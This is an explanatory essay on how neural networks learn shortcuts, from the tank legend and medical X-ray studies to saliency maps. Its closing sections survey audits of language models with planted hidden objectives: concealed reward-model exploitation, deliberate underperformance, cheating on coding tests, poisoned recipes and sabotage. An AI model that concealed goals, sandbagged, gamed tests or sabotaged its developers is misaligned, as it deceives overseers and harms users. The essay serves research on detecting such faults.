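### Where are the ruined deployments?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen accepts that such failures happen but doubts that they are common or serious. If they were, he argues, people could name plenty of deployed systems that dataset bias had made entirely useless, and would not need a fictional story from fifty years ago. He adds that people routinely use image networks in new settings with considerable success.

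Branwen supports this with results that Torralba and Efros published in 2011. A classifier for cars dropped from 57% to 36% when it was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. He interprets the results optimistically, because none of the classifiers fell to nearly zero. The medical networks also lost a good part of their performance in new hospitals but kept some of it.

However, a system can fail at its practical purpose without being "entirely useless." Zech and colleagues considered using their network for screening, and for each test set they chose a threshold that would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. The network then raised false alarms for about 294 of every 1,000 patients without pneumonia on held-out X-rays from the two training hospitals, and for about 770 in Indiana. The AUC had dropped only from 0.931 to 0.815, but no clinic would want a screening tool that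 flags three quarters of patients without pneumonia. The false-alarm rate was just as high on the NIH X-rays alone, which did not show in the pooled result.

Many faulty systems also never reach deployment. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* notes that researchers developed many models for COVID-19, but very few did well in real-world clinical tests. Shortcuts may not have caused all of those failures. Still, if clinical tests stop most bad systems, we should expect to find shortcuts in many prototypes but few products, however common the fault is in laboratories. Branwen partly agrees, since he expects a network with this fault to show warning signs before anyone relies on it.

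The lack of reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. To discover that a deployed system relies on a shortcut, somebody has to compare its answers with the truth and work out why they differ. Researchers can do this because they have labelled pictures and time to study them. A clinic that uses a program to save work may have neither, and a company that finds such a fault in its own product has little reason to publish it.

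The examples from actual use are suggestive but incomplete. Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial product, responds to ink, but nobody has shown that this harms patients. In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Branwen suggests that too few Black faces in the training data could have caused this, but Google did not explain the error. The closest match in subject predates neural networks. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. In battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the smell of the fuel or its canisters. The dogs had learned the wrong way to recognise a tank, but this was only one of several reasons the programme failed.

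The best-documented cases all come from research, so Branwen's objection holds against the claim that shortcuts have ruined many products. It is much weaker against the claim that a model can score well on held-out data by using the wrong criterion. Zech, DeGrave, Lapuschkin and their colleagues each showed this by experiment, with ordinary methods and data that other researchers already relied on.

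## Why do networks learn such cues, and do modern ones still?

A network could have relied on either the lungs or the signs of the hospital in the pneumonia study's X-rays, and on either the horses or the tags in the horse pictures. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns a shortcut when the data contain one and training favours it over the intended criterion.

Many shortcuts come from ordinary facts about the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can label most pictures of cows correctly by detecting grass. Such a network fails on a cow on a beach. Standard training strengthens any feature that separates the categories, even if people wouldn't use it to define those categories. When shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks output "elephant", because texture is enough to classify most of their training pictures.

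Which feature a network learns depends on its architecture, the training data, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the loss function (the formula that expresses the errors as a single number to reduce). The experiment with stars and moons shows the effect of architecture. The network that learned location had a separate weight for every point of the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, could not have used that shortcut.

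Location was probably the easiest cue to learn. The first step of training raises the weights of points where stars are bright and lowers the weights of points where moons are bright. Because stars and moons never appeared in the same corners, a single unit that sums its weighted inputs could separate them after that one step. Counting white pixels would use only the difference in size, and recognising an outline requires combining many points.

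Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". This explains little unless we can tell beforehand which solution is easy. In a model with only two inputs, we can define one kind of ease exactly.

### Brightness against shape

Suppose a program has already reduced each photograph to two numbers, one for its brightness and one for how tank-like the shapes in it are. Every photograph is

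x = y(3, 1),

where y is +1 if there is a tank and −1 if there isn't. Photographs of tanks are therefore (3, 1) and photographs of empty forest are (−3, −1). Either number gives the right answer every time, but brightness varies three times as much as shape. The network multiplies the two numbers by weights a and b, adds the products and outputs "tank" if the sum is positive.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both weights start at zero, every photograph pushes them in the direction (3, 1). After any number of steps they are c(3, 1) for some positive c, and the output is

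3c · 3y + c · y = 9cy + cy = 10cy.

Brightness supplies nine tenths of the output and shape one tenth.

Now suppose the army takes new photographs in mixed weather, so that brightness is +3 or −3 at random. When brightness disagrees with the label, the output is −9cy + cy = −8cy, which has the wrong sign. This happens half the time, so accuracy is 50%, although the weights (0, 1), which use only shape, would score 100%. More training on the old photographs would increase c without changing the ratio of the two weights.

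The training score could not have favored shape, because any weights with 3a + b > 0 classify the old photographs perfectly. Half of all possible directions for (a, b) meet this condition. Only about a fifth of those also satisfy b > 3|a|, which is required to classify correctly when brightness is random. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

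Something other than the score then determines which network training produces, and in the two-input model it can be the starting weights. If they start at (0, 6), the network already classifies every photograph correctly and with high confidence, so there is hardly any error to correct. With cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classification, and a step size of 0.5, brightness would take more than 100,000 steps to outweigh shape. This is an extreme example of the sensitivity that D'Amour and colleagues found in practice. They argue that biased data can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained identically on the same data should then all fail in the same way, and theirs did not.

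### What a few exceptions change

If brightness indicates the wrong label in 10% of the training photographs, nine tenths of them are y(3, 1) and the rest are y(−3, 1). The first step follows the average of the photographs, each multiplied by its label, which is (2.4, 1). For a photograph of a tank, the output is then proportional to 2.4 × 3 + 1 = 8.2 if the brightness is as usual and to −2.4 × 3 + 1 = −6.2 if it is an exception. The network gets every exception wrong, so it scores 90%, the same as the "cloudy" rule.

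As training continues, the network's error on the ordinary photographs shrinks, so the exceptions have more influence on each step. With the same loss function and step size as before, the network classifies the exceptions correctly after about 20 steps. If only 1% of the photographs are exceptions, it needs roughly 300.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, cite proofs of where this process ends. When some set of weights can classify every example correctly, a linear network like this one converges on the solution with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest example. For weights with a² + b² = 1, the margin here is the smaller of 3a + b and −3a + b, or

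b − 3|a|.

This is largest when a = 0 and b = 1, so in the long run the network uses shape alone. During training, the brightness weight levels off at about 0.37 while the shape weight keeps growing, ever more slowly. A small share of counterexamples can therefore be enough to teach the network shape, if training continues long enough to fit them. If the makers stop after a few steps because 90% accuracy looks satisfactory, they get a network that classifies by brightness.

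A real network can also fit the exceptions by memorising them, while still relying on brightness. The two-input model cannot do this, but it can if each photograph has its own scratch, represented by an extra input that is 10 for that photograph and zero for all others. With 100 training photographs, 10 of them exceptions, the largest-margin solution classifies all 100 correctly but uses the scratches to correct the exceptions. New photographs have different scratches, so brightness still outweighs shape on them. With 300 training photographs, 30 of them exceptions, shape outweighs brightness. More photographs of the same kind can therefore help when the confound is partial, but not when it is total.

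### Simple features and complicated ones

Another limitation of the model is that it assumes the network can already compute both features. Brightness is little more than a sum of the pixels in a photograph, but a network has to learn several layers to compute anything like the shape of a tank. A feature's complexity may therefore matter more than how much it varies.

To study this, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a network would need to separate two classes using that feature. For the simplest feature, all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and the negative ones on the other. For more complex features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands.

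Researchers built artificial data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which was enough for a perfect score, and trained networks of several architectures on it. All of the networks used only the simple feature. Their accuracy fell to chance when that feature was scrambled, but didn't change when all the banded features were scrambled, even when there were 249 of them. Once the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the banded ones, so those weren't too hard to learn.

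Shah and colleagues call this tendency extreme simplicity bias, and they proved that it occurs in a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. The proof holds even if the two classes are much closer together on the simple feature than on the complicated one. The two-input model does not describe this case well, because the solution with the largest margin would use all the features, and the trained networks did not find it.

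The same thing happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Another of their experiments suggests that exceptions in the training data may not be enough to stop networks from relying on a simple feature. The simple feature was now right only 95% of the time, while every banded feature was always right. The networks classified between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly but scored only about 95% on held-out data, because they still used only the simple feature. Trying many training settings did not change this. As with the scratches, the networks seem to have memorised most of the exceptions instead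 of learning a better rule.

These results come from data designed to make the effect visible. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They offer a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks and real photographs, one can guess that brightness is simpler than the shape of a tank, but the theory doesn't provide a measure of how much simpler.

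Balanced data may not remove the problem either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can do harm without any obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is more complicated for the network than another.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a version of the tank problem with birds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and called the resulting dataset Waterbirds. In its training set of 4,795 pictures, 95% of waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had forest. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 pictures.

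They trained a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The table gives its average accuracy, weighted to match the mix in the training set, and its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The first row shows how a rule that used only the background would score.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 95% | 0% |
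| Ordinary training, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary training, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Training on the worst group's error, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After one pass, the network behaved almost exactly like the background rule. Longer training helped a great deal, as expected from the two-input model. After 300 passes, the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. But it still misclassified 40% of new pictures from the worst group, so it had evidently memorised some of the exceptions.

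The last row shows group distributionally robust optimisation, which reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average error. In the two-input model, giving the exceptions as much total weight as the ordinary photographs changes the first step from (2.4, 1) to (0, 1), which uses shape alone. The method requires a label for the background of every training picture, so somebody must already suspect that the background matters. It also works much worse when the network can fit every training example, because the worst group then has no training error left to reduce. After 300 passes it reached only 76.9% in the worst group.

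Waterbirds is artificial, but the same researchers found a similar gap in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. A network trained to tell blond hair from dark hair was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% in the worst group. The collection has few blond men, and the network had learned to use gender as a cue for hair colour.

### The bird was in the network all along

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may still have learned to recognise birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

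| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the background was removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the network that had never trained on images of waterbirds on land had learned what the two kinds of bird look like, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave the background too much weight.

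This suggests that a network can be repaired by retraining only its last layer, which takes minutes even for large networks. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a small set of pictures in which background and bird were unrelated. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on the standard tests.

They also repeated the experiments of Shah and colleagues with paired pictures. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again got 0% in the worst group. But the researchers could still use the networks' internal features to identify the other half of the picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. They were less accurate for cars and trucks, the most complicated pictures. When even 1% of the training data were exceptions, the method worked well for all three.

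A test can show that a network's output depends on the weather, but the network may also have learned features that could be used to detect tanks. If so, the army in the story might have needed only a modest number of new photographs, of tanks and of empty forest in both kinds of weather, to retrain the last layer. This would not have worked for a network with a single unit that measured only brightness, because it would have had no other features to use.

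### Would a modern network measure the light?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that a modern image network is "highly unlikely" to fail in exactly the way the story describes if its makers follow normal practice. He gives several reasons, some of which protect against a much wider range of failures than others.

Programs usually standardise the brightness of pictures before training. If a program gives every photograph the same average brightness, a network can't use that average to tell them apart. But some programs subtract a single average calculated over the whole collection, which leaves the differences between photographs intact. If cloudy photographs average 90 and sunny ones 150, subtracting 120 turns those averages into −30 and +30, and a network can separate the photographs as easily as before.

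Researchers also train networks on copies of each picture that they have randomly shifted, cropped, recoloured, brightened or darkened. Random changes in brightness break the link between light and label, much as mixed weather would, if they are as large as the difference in brightness between the two days. Both precautions work against cues that somebody has thought of, such as brightness, but neither removes shadows or wet leaves.

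Branwen adds that convolutional networks tend to respond to edges and small patterns instead of overall averages. This makes them less likely to learn to classify images by brightness alone, but the cat with an elephant's skin shows that small patterns can be shortcuts too.

His argument from pretraining is stronger. Pretraining means starting from a network already trained on a large collection of images, usually ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A network trained on ImageNet has learned features that work for many objects in many kinds of light, and further training on 200 photographs would be unlikely to replace them all with a measure of brightness.

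However, the networks in both Waterbirds studies relied on the background even though they were pretrained. ImageNet's categories include many kinds of scenery and texture, so a pretrained network has good features for forest and water as well as for birds. The new task has two categories instead of 1,000, so it needs a new last layer, and that layer has to learn from the new data which features to use. Pretraining therefore supplies a better measurement of shape without giving it any weight in the answer, unlike starting the two-input model at (0, 6).

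Branwen also expects networks trained on large, varied collections to rely less on simple tricks, since few tricks work for many categories at once. This is a good argument for brightness, which would be useless for telling apart 1,000 kinds of object, but a weaker one for cues that belong to one category. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues mention that most ImageNet pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench", a kind of fish, show a fisherman holding it.

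### Real tanks in real weather

A pretrained network can respond to the tank itself. Branwen describes a 2017 demonstration, limited to one picture of a tank, in which covering the sky did not change the network's answer but covering the treads did.

In *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions*, Tunick and Meyers (2017) of the US Army Research Laboratory trained a copy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, on ImageNet, which has a category for tanks. Training took 32 days on a notebook computer. They then tested the network on pictures of army tanks in different weather and terrain.

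The network did well with some tanks under clear skies and with one in a sandstorm. It gave the right label a probability of only 1.2% for a tank under dark cloud, and 2.4% and 4.9% for two tanks in snow. It missed a tank in rain and mud altogether, and its best guess was "valley".

A larger trial used 114 pictures in six settings. Each setting apparently included six pictures without a tank, which leaves 78 with one.

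| Setting | Pictures with a tank | Tanks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Grass field | 12 | 11 |
| Desert | 24 | 16 |
| Beach | 10 | 6 |
| City | 10 | 6 |
| Snow | 10 | 2 |
| Forest | 12 | 2 |

The forest, where most versions of the story take place, was one of the two worst settings. The network mainly missed tanks that were there. This differs from the failure in the story, because a network that measured the light would also output "tank" for empty scenes in the right weather. Tunick and Meyers found no false alarms in the pictures without tanks, but they counted a detection only when this network recognised the tank and a second network recognised the kind of place.

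It is harder to say why the network missed them. ImageNet may contain few tanks in snow, so the network may have learned to rely partly on open ground, or the tanks in snow and forest may have been harder to see. The pictures differed in distance and angle as well as weather, and the researchers did not photograph the same tank in the same place in different weather. They also found by accident that resizing or cropping a picture of a tank in a forest slightly differently changed the order and probabilities of the network's labels, though not the labels themselves.

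### Do bigger collections help?

If large image collections no longer differed systematically, a network should have difficulty telling which collection a picture came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated it with modern networks and with collections that are much larger, more diverse and less carefully selected than those of 2011, and the networks did much better than the earlier ones. They also succeeded on pictures they had not trained on, so they had learned patterns that run through each collection rather than merely memorising examples.

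Part of the change comes from better networks, so the result doesn't prove that collections have become more biased. It does show that they still differ despite their size and variety. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) tries to identify what distinguishes each collection by transforming the pictures so that only certain kinds of information remain. Researchers have since applied the test well beyond everyday photographs. *What Are We Really Measuring* (2026) lists its use on driving scenes, licence plates, text and 15 public collections of brain scans.

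A network's ability to identify which collection an image came from shows only that a shortcut is available. The shortcut becomes a problem when the collection correlates with the label, as it did for the COVID-19 networks trained on data from infected and uninfected patients from different sources. If a team takes all its pictures of tanks from one archive and all its pictures of empty forests from another, a modern network will be better at detecting the difference between the archives than a perceptron was.

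Language models have shown the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" and "nothing" often went with contradictions. BERT scored 82.5% on average, but 65.7% in the worst group when examples were grouped by correct answer and whether they contained such words. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the kind of pretraining used for BERT and GPT-2 had not solved the problem.

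None of these experiments shows how often the largest current models take shortcuts. Branwen cites research in which very large image networks coped better with new kinds of data. There is good reason to expect this, because a model already trained on images of tanks in snow, rain and sunshine has had examples that separate tanks from weather, which the network in the story lacked. Those examples can't help with a confound present in all of the model's training data, and they help only if further training on photographs like those in the story leads the model to use what it learned from them.

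## Can the learned criterion be found before it causes a failure?

In the tank story, the team learns what its network responds to only after the Pentagon has sent the network back. Fraser blamed this on how hard it is to analyse a trained network, but researchers can investigate one without reading its weights. They can change the input and see whether the output changes, or calculate which parts of the input affected the output. If it is a language model, they can also ask it questions. These methods often work when somebody already suspects a particular cue, but are much less reliable otherwise.

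### Changing one property at a time

An external test can show that something is wrong without showing what, and a network can pass the test if the new data contain the same confound.

To identify the criterion, a researcher can change one property of a picture and leave the rest alone, as in the experiment that pasted a source tag onto a Ferrari. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a number. They take pictures that lack the suspected cue and that the network does not put in the class j that goes with it. They add the cue and count how many pictures switch to that class:

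score = P(output is j with the cue added | output was not j without it).

A researcher could test the tank network by darkening 100 sunny photographs of empty forest that it had classified correctly. If the network then classified 97 of them as "tank", the score would be 0.97. Adebayo and colleagues treat a network as relying on a cue if the score is above 0.85, and as sound if the score is below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

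Making such changes in both directions is safer. Suppose a network outputs "tank" if a picture is dark or the leaves are wet. Brightening a dark, wet picture wouldn't change the output, because the leaves are still wet, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that light doesn't matter. Darkening a bright, dry picture would change the output to "tank" and reveal the cue. If the network instead required both darkness and wet leaves, darkening a bright, dry picture wouldn't change the output, but brightening a dark, wet one would.

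In either case, somebody has to suspect the lighting before it can be tested. A low score for brightness does not rule out shadows, film grain or anything else the researcher has not changed.

### Which part of the picture matters?

A saliency map doesn't require a list of features the network might be using. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures, for each point of the picture x, how much the network's output S would change if that point became slightly brighter. The map shows points with a large gradient as bright and the others as dark.

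Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, describe a free program that draws such maps. They quote Yudkowsky's version of the tank story and ask whether the program could have helped the Army's researchers. They tested it with VGG16, a standard image network, and an old photograph of American soldiers operating Renault tanks.

Picasso also makes occlusion maps by covering one part of the picture at a time and recording how the output changes. Branwen describes the result of this test, which was that the treads mattered to the answer and the sky did not. The brightest points of the saliency map also appeared to be on the tank.

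This shows what the maps look like when a network responds to the tank. Henderson and Rothe did not train a network on photographs in which tanks and weather coincided, so they did not show that Picasso would reveal the fault in the story.

Suppose a network measures only average brightness and outputs "tank" for anything below 120, and a cloudy photograph has an average brightness of 90. Covering one of 49 equal squares with pure white, which has a brightness of 255, raises the average by at most 255/49, or about 5. The output stays "tank" wherever the square is, even over the treads, so a map of the results would be flat. The gradient map would be flat too, because every point has the same weight. Neither map would identify brightness as the cause, but a researcher who expected the treads to matter would have good reason to delay the delivery.

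A flat occlusion map can have other causes, though. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering one would have left plenty of evidence in the others.

LIME, the method Marco Ribeiro and colleagues tested with wolves and huskies in 2016, hides several parts at once. It divides a picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs,

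g = c + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + bₖzₖ,

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original more closely count for more. If hiding the snow lowers the output for "wolf" by 0.6 and hiding the animal lowers it by 0.1, the snow gets six times the animal's weight. The formula is a local approximation, meaning that it describes how the network treats variations of this one picture and may be wrong for others.

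*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a passage reporting that people in Ribeiro's test trusted the wolf classifier much less after seeing such explanations. But the snow the classifier relied on was easy to see, and anyone who knows what a wolf is would know that snow isn't part of the animal.

Both methods produce one map per picture, and someone who checks only a few maps may never come across the pictures with the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore had a program group the saliency maps of a whole class by similarity, so that a person has to look at only a few examples from each group. In one group of horse pictures, the maps highlighted the source tag. This method works even if nobody suspects a tag beforehand, but the cue must leave a recognisable pattern in the maps. A tag in the corner does this, but cloud changes the light across the whole picture and might not produce a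 group that stands out.

### Maps that copy the picture

A convincing saliency map may contain little information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in these tests, it can't explain what the network learned.

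The maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed, as they should. Two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers had randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training.

Some methods produce a map by multiplying the gradient by the picture. When the researchers randomised the network, the pattern of positive and negative values in these maps broke down almost immediately, but the shape of a bird was still visible.

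The network that measures brightness shows why this happens. Suppose every weight is −0.01. In a map of gradient times input, a point on the tank with a brightness of 60 gets −0.6, and a point in the trees with a brightness of 100 gets −1. The map is a faint negative of the photograph, and the tank is clearly visible, so the researchers in the story could have taken it as proof that their network had found the tank.

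### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A method can pass these checks and still fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They then compared the maps for these networks with the maps for networks trained without the cue.

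When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at pictures containing it, the maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to try removing the tag, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

The researchers concluded that people would not notice the fault from the maps when pictures lacked the tag. Their figures are less clear, because the maps of faulty and sound networks did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. But in practice, someone with a faulty network has no sound one to compare it with.

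The blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the saliency methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew it was there. Weather is more like the blur than the tag, because it changes the look of a large area without adding an object.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network for recognising dog breeds. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

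| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on a property the user has defined, such as stripes. They were the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty network, and only among those who had received the warning. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Showing people influential training pictures lowered the sound network's rating by the same amount, so the pictures may have just made people more cautious.

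*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. That would be encouraging for automatic checks, but a person looking at an explanation map might not notice a difference that a statistical measure can detect.

### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model may follow a criterion that can't be located in a picture, such as whether the user mentions a certain topic. Researchers test methods for finding such criteria by planting one in a model and having someone else look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the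 model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as the user. They also had the model continue plain text outside the chat format. Both are black-box methods, which use only a model's input and output text. White-box methods also use its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release.

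Three out of four is a good result, but it comes from one model and four teams. A similar game at the UK's AI Security Institute went worse. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers there trained models to underperform deliberately, and that none of ten detection methods reliably identified them.

Human teams can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents as investigators. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the model from the 2025 game and tools for chatting with it, analysing data and examining its activations. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

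AuditBench repeats the exercise with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit it. An agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It makes ten guesses per investigation, which succeeds if any of them is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
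| Changing activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with an unplanted fault.

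AuditBench also shows that agents can find evidence without understanding it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features found features about the input and output of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one among so many possibilities is hard.

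In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) developed a method to make the hidden behaviour more obvious. They trained one model to prefer owls and another to prefer Fanta. The preferences rarely appeared unless somebody asked about animals or drinks, and an investigator who suspected nothing would have no reason to ask about either. But the training also slightly changed the probabilities of words in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on is too small to copy every change, so it mainly copies the strongest and most consistent one.

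Suppose the preference raises the score of the word "Fanta" by 3 units in an ordinary conversation, while the other changes from training lower it by 2.5. The net effect is 0.5, so the word rarely appears. If the add-on copies the whole preference but only a fifth of the other changes, the net effect is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, five times as large. In the experiments, Petri's detection rate rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta.

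This method comes closer than most to finding a criterion nobody suspects, although the researchers told Petri to look for preferences. It also needs the original model for comparison. Talaei and colleagues think it worked so well partly because the add-on resembles the mechanism they used to plant the preferences. Larger add-ons of other kinds also learned the preferences, but they helped Petri find them much less and made Petri worse at finding the preference for owls.

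### Can a model describe what it has learned?

Asking the model would be simpler. Some models can describe behaviours they learned only from examples, but they are usually much worse at this when the behaviour depends on a narrow trigger. Shenoy and colleagues asked models of three sizes with planted behaviours general questions about unusual behaviour. At every size, fewer than 10% of the answers described the planted behaviour.

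They improved on this with an introspection adapter, an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one adapter to work on all of them. It also works on some models it was not trained on. The adapter raised the success rate on AuditBench to 59%, against 53% for the next best method in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since the best earlier tool reaches 58% in AuditBench's own current results.

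With the adapter, a replica of the model from the 2025 game described 16 of 52 planted or related behaviours, compared with two without it. But none of its answers mentioned the objective behind those behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work that out.

An adapter of this kind can also mislead. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried it on seven behaviours, including one where a model adds poisonous ingredients only to fish recipes. Its success rate ranged from zero to 100% depending on the behaviour. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model did not have. Their own method gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false ones. This method needs the model's training data, which the model's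 makers have but an outside auditor may not.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but searching that reasoning for the cue can miss things that other methods detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to translate activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. They rewarded the pair for closely reproducing the original activations. The translations sometimes described a suspicion that the conversation was a test, even when the model had written nothing of the kind.

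*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that signs of this suspicion appeared in 26% of transcripts from a programming test and in under 1% of real conversations. These figures measure how often the translations mention being tested, not how often the model left out the cue that determined its answer. To measure those omissions, researchers would have to plant a cue, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

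### A fault that nobody planted

All the audits so far involve planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than accidental ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a behaviour that arose by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" and the reply was still in Russian, so the word alone was not the cause.

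The translated activations indicated that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, so the researchers checked the training data. They found messages translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. On such data, a model makes fewer errors if it guesses the original language from small clues in the English, just as the network in the story made fewer errors by using the weather.

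Here the team traced an unintended criterion to its source before the model's release, which shows that people can sometimes find what a network has learned. But the team knew something was wrong because the model was answering in the wrong language. The researchers in the story had no such clue, since all 100 of their network's answers were correct. The translations can also contain false details, so the team had to confirm them by other means.

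Obvious faults are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The auditors identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones, but the three had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

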